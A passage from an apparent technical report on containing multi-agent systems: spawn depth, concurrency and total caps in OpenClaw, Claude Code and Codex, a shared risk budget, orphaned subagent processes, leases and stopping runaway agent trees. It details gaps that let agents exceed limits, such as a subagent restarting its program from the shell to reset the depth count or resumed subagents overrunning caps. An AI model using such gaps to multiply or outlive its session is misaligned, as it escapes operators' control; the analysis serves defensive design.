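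Systems also count depth differently. *AgentSpawn* proposes a limit of three levels including the parent, which leaves two generations below it. Claude Code's limit of three excludes the main conversation. With five children per agent, the first rule allows 31 agents and the second allows 156.

The count may start again when work passes from one program to another. Codex's own subagents can run under OpenClaw, but Codex, not OpenClaw, schedules and limits them. A subagent with shell access could also start a new copy of its own program from the command line. That copy would presumably count as a first agent and be allowed the full number of generations below it.

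A limit on children per agent usually caps only how many are active at once, so it doesn't fix the *b* in the formula, which is the number of children an agent starts over its whole life. OpenClaw, for example, allows each agent five active children, and a new child can take the place of one that has finished. If each child takes ten minutes, a parent that keeps all five places filled starts 30 an hour.

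The limit also depends on an accurate count. In September 2026, OpenClaw stopped counting a subagent as active once it had gone two hours without a recorded end, or longer if its time limit was longer. A subagent still working after three hours could drop out of the count, which would make room for another. By late October, OpenClaw counted a subagent of any age for as long as the software could verify what was running it. The two-hour rule still applies to subagents it cannot verify this way.

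It can also be hard to restrict which types of subagent an agent starts. In Claude Code, a main agent's definition can list the types it may start, but according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the program ignores the same list in a subagent's definition. A subagent whose list names only read-only helpers may therefore be able to start other types. Leaving the spawn tool off the subagent's tool list does prevent it from starting any.

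Concurrency caps limit how fast agents can accumulate. If a framework runs at most *C* agents at a time and each takes *t* minutes, it can run about *C* × *T*/*t* agents in *T* minutes. With a cap of eight, ten-minute agents can total 48 in an hour and 384 in eight hours, while one-minute agents can total 3,840 in eight hours. In both cases the agents work for a combined 64 hours, so the cap puts a rough ceiling on spending per hour. It also makes growth linear instead of exponential, which helps a great deal if somebody is monitoring the system, but overnight, 384 agents may finish before anyone looks.

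Frameworks differ in how they handle agents above the cap. OpenClaw queues accepted agents and runs them when a place becomes free. Claude Code instead refuses the spawn call and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Later calls succeed once the number of running subagents falls. Refusing the call avoids a backlog, but the model still has to deal with the work it couldn't delegate.

Claude Code's cap also has gaps. It doesn't apply in sessions that use the ultracode effort setting. It counts forks that a user starts by hand but never blocks them. The program doesn't check the cap when it resumes a finished subagent, so resumed subagents can push the total above the limit. Members of agent teams have separate limits, so a cap of 20 wouldn't by itself have stopped rulestack's run with 22 teammates.

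The most direct way to limit how many agents a task can create is a cap on the total, which applies regardless of the tree's depth or width or how long the task runs. OpenClaw sets one for Swarm, a feature that runs batches of subagents and collects their results. A Swarm group can run up to 32 subagents at once and create up to 200 in total. These limits cover only subagents whose results Swarm collects. If one of them starts an ordinary subagent, the new subagent goes into its parent's queue and appears to fall outside the group's total.

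Total caps are awkward to set. A cap of 200 agents would stop a 300-file audit that uses one agent per file with a third of the files unread. One runaway branch could also use up the cap before the useful branches start. And the cap doesn't limit how many tokens each agent uses. Rulestack's teammates used about 106 million tokens each, so 200 such agents would use about 21 billion.

Turn limits restrict spawning only indirectly. An agent with ten turns that makes four spawn calls in each can have 40 children. At that rate, the first agent and three generations of descendants total 65,641 agents, none of which has exceeded its turn limit. Reaching the limit also doesn't always end an agent's work. When a Claude Code subagent reaches it, the program marks the output as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent.

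Time limits are more useful when combined with other limits. *AgentSpawn* proposes a limit of 30 minutes per child, and OpenAI gives each worker in a spreadsheet job the same limit by default. If this is the only limit, a parent can keep replacing expired children with new ones. A deadline for the whole task, together with a cap on how many agents it can run at once, would limit the agents' combined running time, though not the total number of agents created.

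### Current defaults

The three products set these limits very differently. The newest official figures for Codex here are from June, so OpenAI's defaults may have changed since then.

| Framework and date of documentation | Depth | Children per agent | Running at once | Total for a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, October 25, 2026 | 5 | 5 active | 8 per spawning session | None for ordinary subagents; 200 per Swarm group |
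| Claude Code, November 23, 2026 | 3 | No separate limit | 20 per session, with exceptions | None |
| Codex, June 17, 2026 | 1 | No separate limit | 6 open threads | None listed |

Research frameworks tend to set a default depth of three. Srivastava and colleagues use this default with up to five agents in parallel, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* uses it as a setting that users can change. Neither paper offers experimental evidence for choosing three over two or four. Three may simply leave room for some nesting while keeping trees small enough to understand.

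Codex has the strictest default depth. OpenAI advises users to keep it unless they specifically need recursive delegation, and warns that the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost or unpredictability of deeper trees. The 826 child tasks that Cross reported would still have stayed within both default limits if every task was a direct child of the first agent and finished threads closed to make room for new ones.

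OpenClaw's defaults are looser than they look, because the cap of eight applies to each agent that spawns and the server as a whole has no cap. OpenClaw also gives a nested agent's children a fresh budget. The cap of eight should rarely matter for ordinary subagents, since an agent may have only five active children. With five children per agent over five generations, the defaults allow 3,905 subagents to be active at once. Before reaching that number, the server would probably run out of memory or the model provider would start refusing calls.

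As recently as September, OpenClaw described the same setting as a global cap of eight places shared by all subagents. It also blocked new subagents once 50 finished results were waiting for delivery, but by October it only warned about such a backlog, starting at 25 results. The newer design prevents one busy session from taking places from another, but an operator who relied on the old number would now badly underestimate the worst case.

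Claude Code, by contrast, has lowered its nesting limit. Anthropic introduced nesting in June 2026, in version 2.1.172, with a limit of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". By November the default was three. The concurrency cap requires version 2.1.217 or later, so the first releases with nesting appear to have lacked it. A depth limit of five is a weak safeguard against concurrent trees by itself, because it still allows 364 agents when each agent creates only three children.

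Users can change many of these limits. Claude Code reads its depth and concurrency limits from two environment variables, and setting the depth to 1 turns nesting off. OpenClaw accepts a depth of 1 to 5 and a maximum of 1 to 20 active children per agent, so a full tree at the highest settings would hold more than three million agents.

### Making subagents say what they will keep

Ehrlich and Blackman instead try to prevent pointless handoffs, in which a subagent passes on its whole task. To delegate to another subagent, a subagent in Volt must fill in two extra fields, one describing the work it is handing off and the other describing the work it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the software rejects the call with an instruction to do the work directly.

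Ehrlich and Blackman's rule targets the chain described earlier, in which each agent passes on its whole task. A depth limit of five would also end such a chain, but only after it had created five useless subagents. The rule can reject the first useless handoff by a subagent. The first agent is exempt, so it may pass on its whole task, but this wastes at most one agent. Read-only exploration agents are also exempt, but they can't spawn subagents anyway.

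Ehrlich and Blackman argue that Volt needs no depth limit. They reason that each handoff must leave a smaller job than the one before, so the recursion has to end with an agent doing the work itself. They call this a structural guarantee.

The argument works only if something measures the size of the job, and the software has only the model's own description. It can easily reject an empty field, but a subagent might write "I will review the result" and hand off everything else, and its child could do the same. Another model or a person would have to decide whether that review counts as real work. The subagent doesn't have to be deceptive, since reviewing the result is a sensible task for a manager to keep.

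Accurate descriptions wouldn't be enough either. If each agent keeps 1% of its job and hands off 99%, every job is smaller than the last, but after 100 generations more than a third of the original work remains. Proving that the process ends requires a minimum reduction at each step, such as one whole file per agent. Jobs can also grow. An agent checking one screen may decide that it needs to check the login system too, and the rule doesn't compare the new job with the original one.

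A larger gap is that the rule doesn't apply when an agent splits its job among two or more siblings. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that siblings don't form a chain, but siblings can have children. They describe nothing that would stop a sibling from making another parallel split, or its children from doing the same. The tool that starts one subagent per line of a file can nest, because its subagents have the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this never led to infinite recursion in their use, "likely because each level of nesting operates on a strictly smaller unit of work". That explanation is plausible, but it describes the model's usual behavior, which the software doesn't enforce.

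Even a perfect version of the rule could allow an enormous tree of agents. Suppose an agent with 4,096 files gives half to each of two subagents, which divide their halves in the same way until every agent at the bottom has one file. Each handoff shrinks the job, and the process ends after twelve generations, but by then the task has created 8,191 agents, as in the first example.

The evidence from testing is also thin. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation on the OOLONG benchmark and conclude that the rule is sufficient in practice. But Volt's list tool handled most of the processing in that benchmark without starting subagents, so the rule may rarely have applied. The rule adds little overhead and catches a real mistake early, so it is a good addition to a depth limit and a total cap, but it shouldn't replace them.

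### Sharing one risk budget across the tree

The limits so far treat every agent as equally risky. Wang (2026) argues in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* that the decision to create an agent should be separate from the decision to let it do anything irreversible. Suppose an agent has to repair a website that customers are using. Its subagents can study the fault and draft repairs in disposable copies of the code, where a mistake wastes only computing time. The danger comes when a subagent asks for a password or for permission to put its repair on the live site.

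In Wang's design, the whole tree shares one risk budget, δ, which is the highest acceptable probability that the task causes a catastrophe. The operator defines what counts as one. New subagents start in a sandbox that makes the catastrophe impossible, and creating them costs nothing from the risk budget. When an agent requests a dangerous action, a separate program called the governor estimates an upper limit, *a*ᵢ, on the probability that the action causes the catastrophe. It approves the request only if enough of the budget remains, and subtracts *a*ᵢ before the action goes ahead. So the rule is

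*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … ≤ δ.

If every estimate is an upper limit, the probability of at least one catastrophe is no more than δ. The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With a budget of 5% and an estimated risk of 1% per action, a task can take five dangerous actions, regardless of how many agents it has.

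A parent can pass part of the budget to its children but can't copy it. If it has 5% and spends 1%, its children can have 4% between them. OpenClaw's concurrency limit instead gives each new parent a fresh allowance of eight. A framework could apply Wang's principle to the number of agents as well. A task might start with an allowance of 200 agents, and each parent would have to divide its share among its children, so nesting couldn't raise the total.

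Wang also calculates what happens when real-world authority spreads down a tree of agents without a shared budget. Suppose each agent with authority creates an average of *m* candidates, and each candidate has a probability *s* of receiving authority too. The product *ms* is the authority reproduction number, which resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease. The line of authorised agents eventually dies out if *ms* is below one, but may continue forever if it is above one.

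Wang assumes that each authorised agent has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that any agent in the tree causes one is then 1.23% at a reproduction number of 0.6, 9.68% at exactly one, and 51.86% at 1.4. Making each agent safer greatly reduces the total risk at 0.6 but hardly reduces it at 1.4. Cutting the risk per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% only lowers the total at 1.4 to 51.10%, because a tree that never dies out keeps adding agents, each of which could cause a catastrophe.

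Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw subagents usually inherit much of their parent's access, so *s* is close to one and the reproduction number is close to the average number of children. Any tree that grows is therefore above the threshold. A depth limit stops it from growing forever, but the risk still rises with its size. With the same 0.5% risk per agent, the tree of 31 agents has about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the tree of 156 has about a 54% chance. These figures assume that agents fail independently. Real agents don't, since many run on the same model and share its weaknesses, so the figures only illustrate how the risk grows.

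Wang's other experiment compares charging a risk budget when an agent starts with charging it when the agent acts. In 200,000 simulated tasks, a parent chose the most promising of several candidates and let only that one act. The risk budget was 5%, and each charge was 1%, so charging at the start allowed only five candidates. When only the chosen candidate incurred a charge, the best number of candidates was 14. The average value of the result, after subtracting computing costs, rose from 0.6971 to 0.7372, or 5.75%. The simulation contained no language models. It shows that delaying the charge can help when the parent is good at choosing candidates and the sandbox keeps them from acting before they are chosen.

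Wang doesn't offer a way to find trustworthy values for *a*ᵢ, which is the hard part. Even an estimate that is right on average can fail. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Counting every request as a 1% risk is correct on average. But if parents handle the easy requests themselves and send the governor only the difficult ones, and those are also the dangerous ones, every approved action carries twice the risk the governor counts. The estimate has to account for how the request reached the governor, and in a deep tree several agents may have filtered it first.

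The risk budget also doesn't limit the number of agents. If sandboxed agents start more than one child each on average, the tree can keep growing and use unlimited computing power without spending any of the budget. Wang therefore keeps separate limits on computing power and on how many agents run at once.

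## Making subagents end when their parent ends

Capping the number of agents a task creates doesn't limit how long each one runs. Even a single subagent that stays within every limit can outlive its parent, and so can the programs it started, because operating systems allow this by default.

On Linux and macOS, every process has a parent, which is the process that started it. When the parent dies, the kernel (the core of the operating system) leaves the children running and assigns them a new parent. This is usually process 1, which runs from boot to shutdown and is systemd on most Linux machines and launchd on a Mac. It collects the exit code of each adopted child that finishes, but it doesn't check whether the child is still needed. Windows also leaves the children running, but doesn't assign them a new parent.

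By default, a child process keeps running after its parent ends, which is useful when a script launches a web server that should outlast it. This rarely causes trouble in everyday work because terminals do some of the cleanup. Pressing Ctrl+C interrupts every process in the terminal's foreground group, and closing the window sends a hang-up signal to the programs running in it. Agent frameworks often start their helpers without a terminal, so the helpers receive neither signal.

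### One process tree, three endings

Suppose a parent agent runs as process 100 and starts a subagent as process 200. The subagent starts a tool server, process 300, and a test run, process 400. The parent's cleanup code sends the subagent a stop request. The subagent's cleanup code closes the tool server's input and ends the test run. The tool server exits when its input closes, but the test run never reads its input.

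On a normal exit, the parent's cleanup code runs, then the subagent's, and all four processes end.

A forced kill sends SIGKILL, a signal that a process can't intercept, so none of the parent's cleanup code runs. Process 1 adopts the subagent. The tool server and the test run still have the subagent as their parent, so the kernel doesn't treat them as orphans. The subagent may keep calling its model unless its software detects that the link to the parent has broken.

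If the parent crashes but its software catches the error, its cleanup code can still run before it exits. If the machine runs out of memory and the kernel kills the parent, the cleanup code doesn't run, just as in a forced kill.

| Event | Subagent (200) | Tool server (300) | Test run (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent exits normally | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Parent crashes, but cleanup code runs | Ends | Ends | Ends |
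| Parent crashes abruptly, or someone force-kills it | Survives under process 1 | Survives under the subagent | Survives under the subagent |
| Someone force-kills the subagent | Ends | Ends, because its input closes | Survives under process 1 |

Codex runs its subagents inside one program rather than as separate processes, so they end when the program ends. Their tool servers and shell commands can keep running after that.

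### Reports of leftover processes

The first row of the table assumes that all the cleanup code exists and works, but in Codex part of it was missing. Codex starts a new copy of each local tool server for every subagent. Vaughan explains in *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* that the shutdown routine for a finished subagent ended its shell commands but not its tool servers.

Vaughan collects figures from three bug reports. One user found 1,537 orphaned tool-server processes and 1,319 dead Codex processes on a machine with 64 GB of memory. Together they used about 37 GB of memory and another 40 GB of swap, which is disk space used as memory. In April 2026, a second user counted 791 leftover processes using 13.5 GB. A third found 213 pairs of processes using 13.6 GB, or about 64 MB per pair, and freed all of it by killing them. At that rate, a job with 100 subagents and five tool servers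 each would leave about 32 GB of memory in use.

OpenAI had tried to fix a related fault in February. Traut (2026), in *Process-group cleanup for stdio MCP servers to prevent orphan process storms*, put each tool server in its own process group, so that one signal could reach the server and any processes it had started. When Codex released its connection to a server, the new code signaled the group to stop and killed it after a short wait. Traut added a test confirming that this worked. But Codex never released the connection when a subagent finished, so the cleanup did not run then. Vaughan describes an 11-line patch that would release it, and notes that the reports were still open on April 18. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, lists a later change in version 0.128.0 that terminates tool servers on shutdown "to avoid process leaks".

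In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a Codex user reports that the leftover servers disappeared when Codex itself exited, so Codex was probably still managing them. Vaughan's account, in which process 1 had adopted the leftover servers, therefore can't be true of every case. Cleaning up by hand is risky when Codex is still managing the servers. The user who posted *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances* killed what looked like orphans and got an error from the Codex session that was still using them.

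Claude Code has left behind subagents as well as helpers. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, a copy of a bug report, describes subagent processes that survived a crash, Ctrl+C, a timeout and even a normal exit. In the description of the cleanup tool *cc-reaper*, the developer theQuert puts each leftover subagent at 180 to 300 MB and each tool server at 40 to 110 MB, and estimates that they can add up to more than 7 GB over a day. The description doesn't include measurements from a particular machine. Neither source shows that the leftover subagents were still calling a model, and they may just have been waiting for input that would never come.

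A user of Antigravity, Google's coding editor, reported the largest count. According to *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, 1,706 processes from one database tool server had built up over about 11 days. The user gives their memory as 65 MB each and 14.4 GB in total, but 1,706 processes at 65 MB each would use about 111 GB. The user may have counted each server three times, because each ran as a chain of three programs and the search command would have matched all three. There were probably about 570 servers, which would need about 37 GB at 65 MB each. That is much closer to the 28 GB of swap that became free when the user killed them.

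Leftover helpers can use processor time too. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes* describes four test runs that Cursor's agent had started inside Windows' built-in Linux environment. Each had used a full processor core for between 19 and more than 25 hours. They did not appear in any Cursor window and kept running after Cursor closed. Together, they wasted at least 76 hours of processor time.

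Cursor's team confirmed in a reply that this is a known bug. The wrapper that sandboxes the agent's commands can hang while it starts, and when the agent retries, the old processes stay behind. The suggested workaround is to switch to an older terminal tool, which cleans up properly but has no sandbox to restrict what commands can do.

These faults lie in the frameworks, not in the models' decisions. An Antigravity user reports in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* that test runs left busy processes behind with two Gemini models and with Claude Opus 4.6.

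A zombie is a process that has ended but whose parent hasn't collected its exit code, though some reports also use the word for leftover processes that are still running. A zombie runs no code and uses almost no memory, but it keeps a place in the system's list of processes. In a forum post titled *Bug Report*, a Mac user counted 4,901 zombies under the ChatGPT app. The account had 5,331 processes against a limit of 5,333, and soon no program on it could start another. Killing a parent can leave orphans running, but it clears zombies, because launchd adopts them and collects their exit codes.

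### Subagents that kept working

Only one of these reports, about Factory's coding agent Droid, clearly describes orphaned subagents that were still running the agent loop. In *Mission/subagent worker processes become orphaned at 100% CPU when TUI session dies*, the user harshav167 counted 63 worker agents still running after the terminal had died. They used up all 64 GB of memory on a Mac Studio and crashed it.

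A background service, not the terminal program, had started the workers. When the terminal died, the service kept running, so the workers' parent process was still alive and the kernel did not reassign them. The service had a working routine for stopping a worker, but nothing called it when the terminal's connection dropped. A sweep for orphans every 30 minutes checked only for abandoned terminals.

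According to harshav167, the workers kept trying to call the model, run tools and write to a connection that no longer existed. The report gives no token count, so it's unclear how many model calls succeeded. Its title exaggerates the processor use. The listing shows each worker using 15% to 40% of a core, or about 9 to 25 cores for all 63. The upper end of that range would still saturate the 24-core machine.

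A tool that searched for processes adopted by process 1 would have missed all 63 workers, because their parent process was still alive after the person at the terminal had gone.

### Remedies on one machine

The mildest remedy is a convention that a helper exits when its input closes. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), part of the standard that most agents use to talk to tool servers, recommends that the program that started a server close the server's input, wait for it to exit, and force it to end if it takes too long. The server should exit promptly once its input closes. This works even if the parent is forcibly killed, because the kernel closes a dead process's connections. But the standard doesn't require servers to exit this way, and some don't. *fix(mcp): prevent orphan processes by handling stdin close/end and startup race condition* (jwcrystal, 2026) fixed a server that didn't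 detect the closed input and sometimes ran at full processor use.

A closed connection is also ambiguous, because a brief network fault can look the same as a dead parent. Until June 2026, a short Wi-Fi dropout could kill Codex's helper processes and leave a session unable to use its tools. *Session Resilience at Last* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how versions 0.141 and 0.142 let the helpers survive such a dropout. A month later, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.1* (2026), OpenAI added an option that makes one of these helpers exit when its parent's input pipe closes. Both changes are reasonable, but they conflict, because a helper that tolerates a ten-second silence will also outlive a dead parent by ten seconds.

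The other methods act on the helper from outside. The manual for processx, a package that lets R programs start other programs, compares several of these methods and describes where each one fails.

An exit handler is cleanup code that runs when a program or function ends, whether normally or because of an ordinary error or interruption. It doesn't run if the program crashes outright or someone force-kills it.

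A process group lets one signal reach a child and most of what the child has started. But any process can leave its group by creating a new one, and well-behaved software routinely does. Every program that processx starts gets its own group, so if one of them uses processx to start another, killing the first program's group doesn't kill the second program. This method also requires a running process to send the signal.

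processx can instead put a random label in the child's environment variables, the settings that a program normally passes on to everything it starts. It can then find descendants by searching all running processes for the label, even after process 1 has adopted them. On macOS, security restrictions may hide other programs' variables, in which case the search misses the descendants without reporting an error.

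Linux can also send a signal to a child when its parent dies for any reason, including a forced kill. This adds no runtime overhead, but it reaches only direct children. In the example tree, killing the parent would end the subagent but not the test run, unless the subagent had set up the same signal for its own children. The default signal is a request to stop, which a program can ignore, but the developer can choose SIGKILL instead.

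A supervisor is a separate process that monitors the parent. The supervisor in processx checks five times a second whether the parent is alive. If the parent has died, it sends each registered child a request to stop and kills any still running after five seconds. It works on Windows, macOS and Linux, but only for registered children, and antivirus software sometimes blocks it. It would not have helped with Droid, where the parent service never died.

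Linux's control groups solve the problem of escaping descendants. A process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even when process 1 adopts it, so an operator can kill the whole group at once. A Cursor user who found that pressing stop left a command running asked for this in *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*. The group isn't killed automatically when the agent dies, so another program has to do it.

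Containers can end subagents automatically. A container usually has its own process 1, and when that process dies, the Linux kernel kills every other process in the container. If the parent agent is process 1, any subagents, tool servers and test runs in the container end when it does, even if it is forcibly killed. This is the strongest of the single-machine remedies, but it doesn't cover work that the agent starts outside the container. For the user who ran tool servers in Docker, those servers were in separate containers managed by Docker's background service. Killing the command that requested such a container doesn't necessarily stop the container.

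None of these methods can stop subagents on another machine. The kernel on a laptop can't signal a process on a rented server, and a cloud session isn't a child of the program that requested it. Even if the DN42 agent had run in a perfect container, destroying the container would have left every server it rented running.

### Running agents as ordinary processes

Frameworks often track agents in their own data structures, so they have to build their own scheduling, limits and cleanup. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) instead makes each agent an ordinary operating-system process. The agent receives its task as a command-line argument and its data through standard input, and it writes its result to standard output. An exit code of zero means success. The model has four tools, which run a shell command, start child agents, restart the agent with an empty context window, and end the agent.

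An administrator can therefore use standard tools on Quine's agents. The kernel can limit each agent's memory or processor time, and an ordinary kill command can end it. A parent learns from the exit code whether its child succeeded. In one trial, Ke gave an agent 1,000 files to search and only eight turns. It started 10 children, and some of those started another 25, making 36 agents in three generations. Ke offers this as a demonstration that the design works, not as evidence that it beats other frameworks.

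Quine also inherits the operating system's treatment of orphans. Ke writes that an exiting agent releases its child processes if it doesn't wait for them. On Linux and macOS, "releases" must mean that process 1 adopts them. A Quine agent can start children in the background, so unless Quine's own code ends them, they will keep running and calling their models after the parent exits.

An agent that restarts with an empty context window keeps its process number and remains the parent of its children, but it loses its transcript. Unless it has written down which children it started, it won't expect their results. Those results would then effectively have no recipient, even though the process tree would look healthy.

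As Ke argues, kernel limits contain fork bombs (programs that keep copying themselves), but only once the number of processes reaches the maximum someone has set. The Mac in the zombie report allowed 5,333 processes per user. That limit would protect the computer, but agents could exceed a budget well before reaching it. Killing an agent's process also may not cancel a request it has already sent, because the model runs on the provider's servers.

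### Agents that outlive the session on purpose

People often want an agent to keep running after they close the window, and Anthropic's Claude Code has background sessions for this. A supervisor process runs them and, unlike processx's supervisor, is designed to keep its children alive. It restarts a session that exits unexpectedly and reconnects to sessions after the computer has been asleep. When it restarts a session, the background commands and subagents that the main agent started carry over to the new process.

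At the operating system level, such a session is hard to tell apart from one of Droid's abandoned workers, because both run under a background service with no terminal. The difference is that someone can list a detached agent, and its result has a recipient. Claude Code shows background sessions on one screen, marks those that need an answer, and keeps each finished conversation for the user to open.

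Cloud agents apply the same idea on servers instead of the user's machine. In September 2026, OpenAI opened a public test of an Agents API with durable sessions that can run on OpenAI's servers, according to its *Cathetan rilis* (2026), the Javanese edition of its release notes. OpenAI handles recovery, so the agent's survival doesn't depend on the user's computer. If a schedule starts an agent every night, killing tonight's agent doesn't stop tomorrow's from starting. In Claude Code, a repeating task set with the `/loop` command continues after the user detaches from the session.

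A detached agent can become orphaned without any change in its process. The simplest way is for its owner to forget about it, but it can also be missing from the list the owner checks. Claude Code's screen doesn't give subagents or members of agent teams their own rows. If a user sets a second configuration folder, the sessions there run under a separate supervisor with a separate list. In OpenClaw, the command that lists subagents covers only the current session.

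The agent waiting for a subagent's result can also disappear. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, records a bug in which a resumed session didn't report the background subagents that had been running when the old process exited. OpenClaw handles a missing parent better, by passing the result to whoever requested that parent. In May 2026, however, restarting its server lost any result still waiting for delivery. The newer version retries delivery, as described earlier.

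Time limits would contain all of these cases, but few products set them by default. OpenClaw sets none for subagents. After about an hour with nobody attached, Claude Code's supervisor stops a background session that has finished or is waiting for a message. It doesn't stop a session that is still working, which includes any session with a running subagent or a pending `/loop`, so the limit only ends sessions that already cost almost nothing. Codex's 30-minute limit for each worker in a spreadsheet job seems to be the only default among the three products that ends a working agent.

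Frameworks are also moving more work into the background. Since November 6, 2026, Claude Code has immediately moved tool calls to the background when the tool server runs them as long tasks, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Users can set a variable to make Claude Code wait instead. The change saves time, but it adds another kind of work that can outlast the request that started it.

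### Orphans on other machines

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. In a remote procedure call, a program on one computer calls a function on another and waits for the result. If the calling computer crashes, the other may keep computing a result that no program is waiting for. Bruce Nelson's 1981 doctoral thesis, *Remote Procedure Call*, called such computations orphans and proposed several ways to remove them.

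In the first, extermination, the caller logs each call to disk before making it. After a crash, it reads the log and orders the other machines to kill whatever is still running. An agent framework could do the same by recording every subagent before starting it. The record would also help with the failed spawn call described earlier, where the framework doesn't know whether the child exists. But extermination is slow if there are many calls, and it fails if the network is down or the caller never restarts. An orphan may also have made calls of its own, so the kill order has to reach those calls and any that they made in turn.

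Nelson's second method, reincarnation, doesn't need a log. When a caller restarts, it announces a new, numbered period, and every machine kills the work it was doing for that caller in earlier periods. A gentler version first tries to find each computation's owner and kills only the computations whose owner has gone. Droid's terminal program could simply have reconnected and told the service that its old session was over.

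Expiration, which programmers now usually call a lease, suits agents best. Each call gets a fixed time, *T*, and must request more if it needs it. An orphan has no parent to grant more time, so it ends without anyone having to find it. The machine that runs the orphan enforces the deadline with its own clock, so this works even when the network is down.

In a tree of agents where each parent renews its children's leases, the delay in stopping orphans can add up. Suppose each lease lasts for time *T*, and the first agent crashes at time zero, just after renewing its children's leases. Its children stop by time *T*, but they may renew their own children's leases just before that, so the grandchildren can run until 2*T*. The *d*th generation of subagents stops by *dT*, so with three generations and a one-minute lease, the last orphan stops within three minutes. If every agent instead renews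 its lease directly with the first agent, all of them stop within one minute, but a single broken link can stop the whole tree.

Claude Code already has something like a lease. If the supervisor of background sessions dies on macOS or Linux, the sessions stop unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute. Cloud providers could apply the same rule to sessions on their own servers. Credentials can expire too. OpenAI lets customers set expiration dates on API keys, and administrators can set a maximum lifetime. An orphan that depends on such a key can't call OpenAI's models after the key expires, whichever machine it runs on. Key lifetimes are usually far longer than a minute, though, so expiration is only a backstop for a lease.

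If a lease is too short, a network fault can kill healthy agents, as Codex users found with their tool servers, but a lease that is too long gives an orphan time to spend money or change files. The framework should renew the lease itself, because a model in the middle of a long reply can't do it in time.

Killing an orphan can also cause damage, such as a half-edited file or a lock that nobody will release. Leaving it running has similar risks. *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart* describes leftover tool servers in Cursor that held network ports new copies would need. A parent that restarts and repeats a task is safer if it first makes sure the old subagent has ended, because otherwise two agents may edit the same files.

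### No child outlives its block

Structured concurrency tries to prevent orphans through the design of the program, whereas Nelson's methods remove them after they appear. Martin Sústrik named the idea in 2016, and Nathaniel Smith made the best-known case for it in his 2018 essay *Notes on structured concurrency*. A program may start parallel tasks only inside a marked block of code, and it can't leave the block until all of them have finished. If one fails, the program cancels the others and waits for them to stop. A reader can therefore tell from the code where in the program every task will have ended.

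For agents, the rule means a parent can't deliver its final answer while a subagent is still running. Codex's usual workflow comes close. OpenAI says Codex waits for all the results the user requested, combines them and closes the agents' threads. OpenClaw, as described earlier, does the opposite.

The main objection to this rule is that one stuck subagent holds up every agent above it, so each wait needs a deadline. Waiting also has to use few resources, which it didn't for parent agents in Codex's goal mode.

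The other objection is that some tasks should outlast the agent that starts them, such as monitoring a website for a week. Smith's design allows this if the task belongs to an outer block that lasts longer. OpenClaw does part of this by passing a subagent's result to its grandparent, but it would also have to end the subagent when the grandparent ends.

The rule covers only the tasks that the program tracks. Even if Codex had waited for every subagent and closed every thread, its tool servers would still have piled up, because its code didn't treat them as part of the subagent's work. A forced kill also ends the program before it can cancel anything. So a framework that adopts the rule still needs a container or something similar for its local processes, and leases for anything it starts on another machine.

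## Stopping a running tree of agents and clearing what is left

Leases, containers and structured concurrency only help if someone set them up before the task began. Otherwise, an operator has to stop a running tree of agents without them. The safest order is to block new spawning, stop the agents, check that none remain, and then remove schedules, queued retries, rented machines and credentials. In a different order, new agents can appear while the operator is killing the old ones, or something left behind can restart the work.

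### Blocking new agents first

Suppose a stop command lists 12 running agents and kills them one by one. Agent 7 requested a subagent just before the command made its list, and the framework is still creating it.

| Seconds | Stop command | Framework | Agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | | Accepts agent 7's request for a subagent | 12 |
| 0.1 | Lists 12 agents | | 12 |
| 0.4 | | Finishes creating agent 13 | 13 |
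| 0.5 to 1.5 | Kills agents 1 to 12 | | 1 |
| 1.6 | Reports 12 of 12 stopped | | 1 |

The command's report is accurate, but agent 13 is still running. Its parent is no longer running, and if agent 13 has the spawn tool, it can start a new tree of agents. Running the command again may stop agent 13, but it could already be creating agent 14 by then.

The number of agents that escape is at most about the spawning rate multiplied by the 1.4 seconds between the listing and the last kill. A tree that starts 30 agents an hour would leave one behind in about 1% of stops, so a developer who tests the command on a quiet system will probably never see the fault. A tree that starts ten agents a second could leave 14 behind every time.

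Once nothing can spawn, the number of agents can only fall. The block also has to cover requests the framework has already accepted, such as agent 7's. The framework can refuse to create those agents, or it can finish creating them and list them before the killing starts.

Unless spawning is blocked, it is unsafe to kill either the children or the parent first. If the children die first, their parent may treat them as failed and start replacements. If the parent dies first, its children may keep running, as OpenClaw's do by design, and the operator may lose the best record of what they were doing. Agents that run as Linux processes in one control group are easier to stop, because killing the group also kills any processes they start in the meantime.

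The three main products can only partly block further spawning. An OpenClaw operator can lower the depth limit during a runaway, but the lowest setting is 1, and OpenClaw always lets the main agent spawn. Taking tools away from the person who made the request usually doesn't affect subagents already running, because each one keeps a copy of that person's permissions from when it started. New server-wide restrictions do affect them, so an operator should restrict tools at that level.

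Claude Code reads its limits from environment variables, which an operator normally can't change while the program is running, so the practical way to block new spawning is to stop the main session. In Codex, only the first agent can spawn at the default depth of 1, so an operator should stop that agent before its subagents.

### What a stop command reaches

OpenClaw has a cascade stop, so cancelling an agent also cancels all its descendants. The `/stop` command in the main chat stops the tree that chat started, but leaves trees started by other chats on the same server running.

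Resetting an OpenClaw conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents, including any that report to a different session from the one that controls them. If the framework can't cancel them all, the reset reports a failure before it clears anything, and the user can inspect the remaining tasks and try again. This is a good rule because clearing the conversation first would erase the explanation of why those subagents existed while they were still running.

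The cascade still does not stop shell commands that an agent deliberately started in the background. Restarting the server isn't a reliable substitute because OpenClaw can resume interrupted subagents.

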